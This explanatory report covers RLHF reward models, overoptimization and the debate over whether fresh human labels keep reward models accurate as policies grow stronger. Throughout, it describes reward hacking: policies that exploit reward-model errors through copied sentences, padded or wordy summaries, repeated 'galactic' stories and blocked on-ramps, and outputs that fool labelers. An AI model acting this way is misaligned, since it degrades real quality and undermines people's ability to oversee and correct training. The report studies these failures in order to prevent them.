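# Can Fresh Labels Keep a Learned Reward Model Accurate as the Policy Grows Stronger?

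## How reward models are learned, and the disagreement about keeping them accurate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on tasks where people can recognize good work but cannot write down a formula for it. People compare samples of a model's output, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the first model then trains to score well by those predictions. Researchers first made the method popular on simulated robots and Atari games, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues recount in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), and it later became a standard stage in training chatbots. The reward model predicts well on outputs like the ones it learned from, but training changes the first model's outputs, so the predictions can become less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether collecting fresh human judgments during training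 can keep them accurate however capable the trained model becomes.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a model that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI to write short summaries of Reddit posts. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and shifts toward whatever earned a higher numerical reward. The system, here the summarizer, is called the *policy*. Given a post $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible summary $y$, and it writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

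The *true reward* is the quality the designers want. For Stiennon and colleagues, it was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Nobody can compute it, so training instead uses a *reward model*, which is fitted to human judgments and takes a post and a summary and returns a single number.

### One pass of training

Stiennon and colleagues first trained an ordinary language model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, using a filtered set of 123,169 posts. They then collected summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the original poster, and paid labelers to pick the better summary from each pair. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labelers compare summaries instead of scoring them because people are bad at scoring consistently on an absolute scale.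 Comparisons are not perfectly consistent either. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

To turn choices into scores, the usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the summary the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the formula converts a difference in score into a probability of winning the comparison. Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a one-point lead raises the chance to 73% and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

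Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all the comparisons. A comparison contributes 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points higher and 2.13 if it scores that response two points lower, so confident mistakes dominate the fitting. The reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

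Only differences between scores enter the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that adding ten points to every score changes no predicted probability, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of the human-written summaries. A score of 4 means that labelers would probably prefer that summary to one of the same post that scores 2, but it doesn't mean that the summary is good.

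Now the policy trains. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The score is not the whole of the reward, though. The quantity that the policy maximizes is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. If a summary has become twenty times likelier than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3 and the policy pays $3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and its starting point, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons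 for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of summary, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model learned from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same objective, and warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

How strong is the pull toward high scores? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper that the summarizer grew out of, give the policy that would be optimal under such a penalty:

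$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The experiments on summarizing news articles used $\beta = 0.1$. At the optimum for that setting, an extra half point of score multiplies a summary's odds relative to its rivals by $e^5$, or about 150, even if the half point is a mistake. Actual training moves toward this optimum but stops short of it.

This method worked for the summarizer. Labelers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the rate was 43%.

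### Why the outputs change, and what a labeling round does

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a typical size, allows about $10^{216}$ strings of 48 tokens, the maximum length in the Reddit project. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set of comparisons. A reward model must therefore extrapolate from a tiny sample, and Chaudhari and colleagues list wrong scores on unfamiliar inputs among the basic limits of the method. This matters little early in training, when the policy's summaries resemble the ones people labeled. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward outputs that score highly, including those whose scores are too high. If training goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called *overoptimization*.

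Bias against shorter summaries is a small, well-measured example of reward model error. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate group of people. Training on such scores pushes policies toward wordiness, and the trained policies did write longer summaries.

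Metrics that aren't trained on human choices can also become less accurate as the policy changes. ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The learned reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on summaries from that policy.

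The remedy is a *labeling round*, in which developers sample outputs from the current policy, have people judge them, and refit the reward model with the new judgments included. Judgments of the current policy's outputs are called *on-policy labels*. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate, while a labeling round moves that region along with the policy.

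Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh labels almost continuously. They fitted the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. A bug in any one part broke the whole system, and by the time they had identified a careless labeler, that person's answers might already have shaped the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues worked in batches the following year.

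### Two kinds of error

*Prediction error* means the reward model's scores differ from what the labelers would have said. *Labeling error* means the labelers' own judgments differ from the true reward.

The length bias is prediction error. People often preferred the shorter version, and more comparisons of that kind would teach the reward model that they do. Ziegler and colleagues encountered labeling error. Their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers chose the copied summaries over the human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers had wanted something else, and they suspected that labelers were checking mainly for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would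 not have helped, since the reward model was already predicting their choices correctly. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the problem by training and monitoring the labelers much more closely.

The choice of labelers can also cause labeling error. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF rests on the assumption that labelers' judgments in a controlled setting mirror what users will want.

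### The two positions

One position holds that developers can manage a reward model's prediction errors by collecting more labels. The reward model only has to be right about the summaries the current policy tends to write, and developers can always collect labels on those. If the policy quickly learns to exploit errors, developers must collect labels more often, and *label efficiency*, the true improvement gained per label, falls. Proponents of this view expect the amount of labeling needed to stay manageable as policies become more capable.

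Others argue that more capable policies find the reward model's errors faster than people can correct them with new labels. Each round of labeling corrects the errors that the policy has just exploited and leaves others in place. Fresh labels might still work in principle, but the number required could grow so steeply that developers end up training with a reward model that is already wrong about the policy's current outputs.

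Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, debated whether fresh labels are enough to keep a reward model accurate. Greenblatt thought they would be, and Gleave doubted it. The debate took place in the comments on two FAR.AI posts, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). The second post describes a simple strategy that reliably beats Go programs far stronger than any human. Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed mostly about prediction error, and they came to agree that, for ordinary RLHF, their dispute was about how many labels are needed.

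### Checkable answers and AI judges

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning on language models depends less on preference reward models than it did in 2023. For mathematics and code, the standard reward now comes from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code, and developers can train against such rewards for much longer. These programs don't predict human preferences, so they don't make prediction errors in the sense above, though a set of tests can still let incorrect code pass.

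Summaries do not fit this scheme. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article (quoted in Willison, 2024). For work like this, many developers now use a *judge*, a language model prompted to evaluate outputs, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. This reduces the need for human labels, but the judge is also a learned model, and a policy trained on its evaluations can drift toward whatever the judge overrates. Rubrics also include only the criteria their writers thought of. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI responses with a shared, calibrated rubric.

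Baldo and colleagues therefore argue for keeping preference models for tasks where quality is hard to define in writing, and their own experiments show why accuracy is still a problem. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories, and collected no new labels during training. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on an outside writing benchmark eventually fell. By the end of training, at step 200, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

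## What it means for a reward model to hold only near the policy it was fitted on

The story-writing reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, so its accuracy fell only because the stories it scored changed. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same policies that produced its training comparisons. The measured accuracy is an average over those policies' outputs, so it can be high even if the reward model is often wrong about outputs they rarely produce.

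To make this exact, write $r^*(x, y)$ for the true reward, put it on the same scale as the reward model's score $r(x, y)$, and assume for now that labelers judge correctly. The reward model's average error on the outputs of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\varepsilon^2(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x, y) - r^*(x, y))^2\big]$$

Fitting makes $\varepsilon^2(\pi_0)$ small, where $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the labeled outputs. Training needs $\varepsilon^2(\pi)$ to be small for the policy it is producing. The two are related by a change of weights:

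$$\varepsilon^2(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,(r(x, y) - r^*(x, y))^2\right]$$

If an output has become a thousand times more likely under the current policy than under the one the reward model was fitted on, the reward model's error on that output counts a thousand times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the difference in how well a reward model predicts preferences between outputs from these two policies.

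Training also gives too much weight to outputs that the reward model overrates, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty has $\pi/\pi_0$ proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats evaluating a reward model as an exponentially weighted prediction problem.

Suppose a prompt has three possible summaries, and the reward model scores only two of them correctly. The third is a padded summary that the starting policy writes once in a thousand attempts. The last two columns show the optimal policy under weak optimization toward high scores ($\beta = 1$) and under stronger optimization ($\beta = 0.5$).

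| | True reward | Score | Start | Mild training | Strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 34.5% | 9.2% |
| Good summary | 1 | 1 | 39.9% | 62.4% | 45.2% |
| Padded summary | −2 | 4 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| Average score | | | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2.28 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.46 |
| Average squared error | | | 0.04 | 1.13 | 16.4 |

Only about one in 500 comparisons between the starting policy's outputs would include the padded summary, so the reward model would look nearly perfect on a held-out test. Mild training improves the summaries, but strong training makes them worse than they were at the start, even though the reward model's average score rises almost sixfold.

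### How much a small average error can hide

The damage depends on how much likelier the policy's outputs have become. Define

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which equals 1 at the start and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average score can exceed its average true reward by at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2(\pi_0)}$. After strong training in the example, $C$ is 209 and the limit is 2.74. The actual gap is also 2.74, because all of the error sits on one output and that output absorbed most of the change.

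A better way of using the same reward model can't remove the problem entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use an imperfect reward model to pick a good output from a fixed language model. It proves that for any such method there is some true reward, consistent with the reward model's average error, for which the method falls at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2(\pi_0)}$ short of a better policy whose value of $C$ is no larger than the one in the formula. This is a worst case, and a real reward model's errors may do less harm. But in the paper's experiments on grade-school math problems, where answers can be checked, keeping the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled solutions raised accuracy at first and lowered it once $N$ became large.

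KL divergence is an imperfect guide to $C$, since it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio and $C$ averages the ratio itself. Strong training in the example costs 2.68 nats. If every output had moved by the same factor, that would be a factor of about 15, far below 209. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is $C - 1$. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive on the starting policy's behavior, and they prove that

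$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{score gain}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the starting policy. The three summaries have a correlation of 0.93. For mild training the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.31 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.33. For strong training the guaranteed minimum is a loss of about 1.8, and the actual loss is 1.7. A correlation of 0.93 sounds reassuring, but it covers only a short distance.

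One of their simulations shows what can happen beyond that distance. Average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximize it learned to block highway on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast and strands everyone on the ramp. In their language-model experiment, they treated a large reward model's score as the true reward and trained the policy on a smaller model's score. Training without any penalty cut the median true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. The median was 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty, so using a penalty mattered far more than which one they used. The difference between the two was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

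### The overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward rises and falls as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, replaced the human labelers. It compared pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these comparisons. The gold model's score also served as the true reward.

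They optimized against the smaller models in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes $n$ outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Nothing in the policy changes, but the kept outputs follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the old one is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the start followed

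$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, estimated separately for each method, and they can change with the reward model's size and data.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, $a/2b$, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $a - b \log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$.

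With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2$ (4 nats) with a gain of 1, which takes $n$ of about 150. By $d = 4$ (16 nats), the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve with the same constants peaks at $d = e^3 \approx 20$ (about 403 nats) with a gain of 5.0, and falls back to zero at $d = e^4 \approx 55$. These constants are illustrative, and the comparison doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer. It uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. A distance in nats is therefore meaningful only within a given training method.

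The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which no real training run can have, so it is least reliable for small movements, the ones that matter if developers relabel often. They also tried an alternative with a finite slope, but it extrapolated worse. The peak of the reinforcement learning formula is also very sensitive to the constants. Lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.2 moves it from 403 nats to almost 3,000, while the same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 6.25.

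*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The curve fits these methods too, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for either equation.

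Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had smaller values of $b$ and so a wider useful range. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for both policy sizes they tried. More comparisons also helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for how much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons, labelers see at most $2M$ outputs, so an output rarer than one in $2M$ will probably never come up. Best-of-n sampling turns up outputs about as rare as one in $n$, at a cost of roughly $\log n$ nats. The useful range in nats should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Their theorem makes this precise for a simplified world in which every output's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

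$$\text{true gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, and $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the labels from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The theorem assumes independent draws, which rules out generalizing from one output to similar ones. Real reward models do generalize this way, so the theorem alone would prove little about them, and the experiments are more persuasive. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for much smaller reward models, and the best gold score from best-of-n closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but linear growth in $M$ fitted badly in every case. All the comparisons were between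 outputs of the starting policy, and the theorem assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. These slow returns therefore apply to enlarging a fixed set of labels, and the theory doesn't yet cover collecting labels as the policy changes.

### A test for the next step

With regular labeling rounds, a reward model only has to steer the policy in the right direction until the next round, rather than remain accurate throughout training. Ye and Benton (2026) derive a condition for this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

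An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. Write $A$ for the advantage according to the reward model and $A^*$ for the advantage according to the true reward. A small step of reinforcement learning changes each output's probability roughly in proportion to $A$:

$$\Delta \pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y \mid x)\, A(x, y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The average true reward changes by the sum of these probability changes, each multiplied by that output's true reward:

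$$\Delta J^* \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x, y)\, r^*(x, y)\big] = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x, y)\, A^*(x, y)\big]$$

The second equality holds because $A$ averages to zero on each prompt, so subtracting a constant from $r^*$ changes nothing. The last expression is the covariance between the score and the true reward among the *current* policy's outputs, averaged over prompts. If this covariance is positive, a small enough step raises the true reward.

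For the three summaries, the covariance is 0.23 at the start, −0.05 after mild training and −2.15 after strong training. Mild training has therefore gone slightly past the best point, although its summaries are still better than the starting policy's. The padded summary only had to reach about 3% of outputs for this to happen.

This condition is much weaker than requiring a reward model to be accurate everywhere. The scores can be absurd on outputs the current policy almost never produces, as long as higher scores go with better outputs on average among those it does produce. But the guarantee covers only one small step, because each update changes the distribution over which the covariance is taken, and the covariance must then be recalculated. How long a reward model remains usable therefore depends on how far training moves the policy between labeling rounds and how soon badly scored outputs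 become common as the policy moves.

Ye and Benton tracked the correlation between the two advantages while training language models, with a stronger language model as the expert whose judgments defined the true reward. Training with a positive correlation raised the expert's scores "sometimes but not always". In later rounds of one story-writing run, the correlation was at times positive while the expert's scores fell. The derivation does not rule this out, because it assumes that each output's probability changes independently, whereas a neural network that learns to write one output more often also writes similar ones more often. Ye and Benton also averaged a correlation over prompts, while the formula contains a covariance, in which a few prompts with widely spread rewards can outweigh many where the reward model is right. Measuring the correlation well took on the order of a thousand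 expert judgments.

The correlation remains a useful diagnostic. It fell as training went on, and tended to fall faster for reward models that were easier to overoptimize. Among reward models built by similar methods, those with a higher correlation at the start were the better choice.

### Which errors matter

If the reward model in the example gave the padded summary −8 instead of 4, the score would still be wrong by 6 points, but too low rather than too high. The average squared error on the starting policy's outputs would be the same. Strong training, however, would raise the true reward to 0.83 instead of lowering it to −0.46, because the policy would stop writing the padded summary.

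Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by what they do to training. In the simplest case they analyze, where learning about one output does not affect the others, the rate at which an output's logit (the number that sets its relative probability) grows is

$$\pi(y) \times \big(r(y) - \text{average score}\big)$$

An output that scores below average becomes less likely, so an error in its score usually does no harm unless the output was actually the best one. An error on a very rare output is also harmless at first, because the first factor, the output's probability, is tiny. The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad output, like the 4 given to the padded summary.

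The formula also shows that a common output scoring somewhat above average can gain probability faster than an excellent but rare one, and the policy may then stall on the common output for a very long time. Giving a bad but common output a middling score can therefore slow training, even if the score is too low for the policy to settle on that output in the end. Likewise, underrating a mediocre output can speed training up. Shang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If one was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only outputs that met both could teach it both.

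How can errors on rare outputs be harmless if a one-in-a-thousand summary ruined the example? The answer is in how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors change the trained policy by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$ if the outputs in question start with a total probability no greater than

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10 B^2 T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error among them and $B$ measures the size of the features that the policy uses to represent outputs. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is one in ten at $T = 0$, about one in 220,000 at $T = 1$ and about one in 5 billion at $T = 2$. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so errors may stay harmless for longer than it promises. But no fixed level of rarity is safe for unlimited training. Nor does the policy have to stumble on an exact output for its probability to rise.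 If somewhat longer summaries score well, the policy learns to write longer ones, and very long ones become likelier before it has ever tried them.

Whether an error matters depends on the policy and on how much training remains, so reward models are hard to grade in advance. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't penalize mistakes among outputs scoring below the policy's average. The second measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

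### Label noise and labeling error

Noise from disagreement among labelers cannot be the whole explanation for overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels contained no noise because the gold model always chose the output it scored higher, yet the gold scores still rose and then fell.

They also show why ordinary noise would have a different effect. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If an output's score is $z$ points above average, its true reward is on average

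$$z \times \frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

points above average. With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes progress smaller than it looks, but a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so the curve never turns down. The decline needs noise with a less convenient distribution, or errors that grow as the policy moves away. Gao and colleagues think the second is mainly responsible, and give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will go on lengthening its answers after that has stopped being true.

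Having too few labels is only one reason a reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model with unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs, which converges to the best approximation of the labelers' judgments on those outputs. Unless the model is flexible enough to represent the judgments exactly, a different approximation will generally be better for a later policy.

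Giving more weight to old comparisons between outputs that the current policy has made more likely corrects for the change in policy without new data. This method beat standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot tasks, but it works only while the old data contain enough relevant comparisons. In the three-summary example, about 20 of 10,000 comparisons drawn from the starting policy would pair the padded summary with one of the others. After strong training, those 20 should carry about half of the total weight, so a few odd judgments among them could badly distort the reward model.

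Label noise makes the problem worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed. A single reward model led to overoptimization in both cases. They also trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. In best-of-n sampling, using the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimization with or without noise, but using the average failed when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues used noisier labels, with about a third reversed by chance. The achievable gain still grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, though the fit was a little looser.

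Extra labels on the same outputs average out random mistakes, and labels on the current policy's outputs extend the range in which the reward model is accurate. Neither corrects systematic labeling errors. Experiments with gold models have no such errors, because the model that provides the labels also defines the true reward. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves therefore measure how far a policy can move before the reward model stops predicting the labels, and the curves would look the same if those labels were wrong.

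## The argument that fresh labels can track any policy

Gao and colleagues fitted each reward model only once. The argument that repeated rounds of labeling will keep a reward model accurate, however capable the policy becomes, has four premises. An *exploit* here is a kind of output that the reward model scores much higher than the output deserves.

1. The reward model only needs to be right about the outputs that the policy produces now.
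2. Any exploit that the policy uses turns up in the next batch of samples.
3. Labelers recognize the exploit as bad work.
4. The reward model learns from their correction before the exploit does much harm.

Gleave wrote out an early version of these steps in his 2023 exchange with Greenblatt, to check that he had understood Greenblatt's view. His version ended with a reward model that no policy could exploit. Greenblatt accepted everything except that ending. He expects every refitted reward model to contain exploitable errors, but thinks training can succeed anyway.

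### Being right about current outputs

In Greenblatt's account, each batch of labels supports a limited amount of further training, and developers replace each reward model before the policy's outputs differ much from the ones that model was trained on. Gleave agreed at least that developers deploy the policy and not the reward model, and that people could in principle score every output themselves. The reward model only reduces the number of labels they have to provide.

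But training moves the policy between rounds. Gleave therefore wants the reward model to be accurate on the outputs the policy is likely to try next, and in 2023 he thought reward models weren't accurate enough even for that. In the example of the three summaries, higher scores went with better summaries at the start, but with slightly worse ones by the end of mild training. Greenblatt's answer is to collect labels often enough and to keep the KL penalty, which he regards as part of the method. Frequent labeling costs money, and a strong penalty slows improvement.

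A policy can also return to an old exploit if developers refit the reward model only on the newest comparisons, because the reward model may lose what it learned in earlier rounds. Gleave described the worst case as a policy that bounces from one exploit to another without settling, which he thought would be useless but probably not dangerous. The obvious remedy is to keep all the old comparisons in the training set, but this makes the task harder because the reward model must then be accurate on both current outputs and every earlier kind the policy could easily return to.

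### Exploits in the next samples

An exploit raises the average score only if the policy produces it, and labelers can sample anything the policy produces. An output with probability $p$ is absent from a batch of $n$ samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. After mild training, the padded summary makes up 3.1% of outputs, so a batch of 100 would miss it only about 4% of the time.

Rarer exploits are more likely to be missed but do less damage. An exploit that makes up more than 0.3% of outputs has less than a 5% chance of being missed in 1,000 samples. At or below that share, an exploit that the reward model overrates by six points, like the padded summary, inflates the average score by less than 0.02.

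Many rare exploits can add up, though. Three hundred exploits at 0.3% each would make up 90% of the policy's outputs. Labelers would see bad outputs constantly, but only about three examples of each kind in 1,000 samples. If the reward model learns what the 300 kinds have in common, a single batch of labels might correct most of them. Otherwise, each kind needs its own labels. Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Gleave about the number of labels is over which of these is closer to the truth.

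Samples from the policy also show labelers mainly what the reward model overrates, since the policy learns to write more of it. Labelers rarely see outputs that the reward model underrates, because the policy stops writing them. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the related problem that comparisons gathered during training can leave parts of the output space thinly covered. It proposes a bonus that steers the policy toward those parts so that labelers can judge outputs from them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also argues for choosing outputs actively, because labels collected once from fixed policies waste expensive human feedback.

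Labeling the policy's samples can by itself keep the policy from getting worse through exploits, but it doesn't ensure that the policy finds the best outputs. The samples must also include answers to the kinds of prompts users write, because developers who label only answers to training prompts can miss an exploit that those prompts don't trigger.

### Labelers who can recognize an exploit

Greenblatt states this condition explicitly. In his view, RLHF with fresh labels does not need a robust reward model, but it does need people whom the policy cannot fool, and he treats that as a different problem. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, which produced the copied summaries, met every condition except this one.

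Gleave accepts that enough labels can correct the reward model wherever people recognize the exploit. He thinks the argument fails when outputs are too complex for people to judge, because labelers then can't correct the model's errors.

### Learning from the correction in time

Greenblatt thought the only downside of an exploitable reward model was lower *sample efficiency*, which this report calls label efficiency. He gave several reasons not to worry about this. RLHF was already popular with companies, and the cost of labels did not seem to be holding it back. As far as he knew, larger models needed fewer labels for the same improvement. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to lower the cost further, and he did not expect ordinary trial and error to stop working after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

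His expectation of technical progress has held up. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a method that updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They expect a 1,000-fold advantage at a million labels, but that extrapolates to more than fifty times as many labels as the method needed for the match.

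The claim about scale is harder to assess because both the reward model and the policy can grow. A larger reward model may learn more from each correction, as the wider useful range of Gao and colleagues' larger reward models suggests. A larger policy may find more errors that need correcting. Gleave agreed that bigger models had so far been easier to train with feedback. He thought this was because a big pretrained model already represents a wide variety of tasks, so feedback only has to pick out the right one. He expected labels to become much more expensive once feedback had to teach a model something it could not already do.

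Greenblatt also argued to Gleave that if labels were too inefficient, either careful RLHF should already be doing worse than training on cheaper, less reliable signals, or the trend toward better efficiency must reverse later. Developers have since moved much of their training in mathematics and code to automatic checks. This is weak evidence that labels were too expensive, because automatic checks in those fields are usually more accurate than human preferences as well as cheaper.

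Later evidence favored Gleave on a side point about direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Greenblatt suggested that this method ought to remove the problem. Gleave suspected that the reward model's errors would persist implicitly, and thought an experiment like Gao and colleagues' could test this. In 2024, researchers extended Gao and colleagues' scaling laws to direct methods and found the same rise and fall in the true reward.

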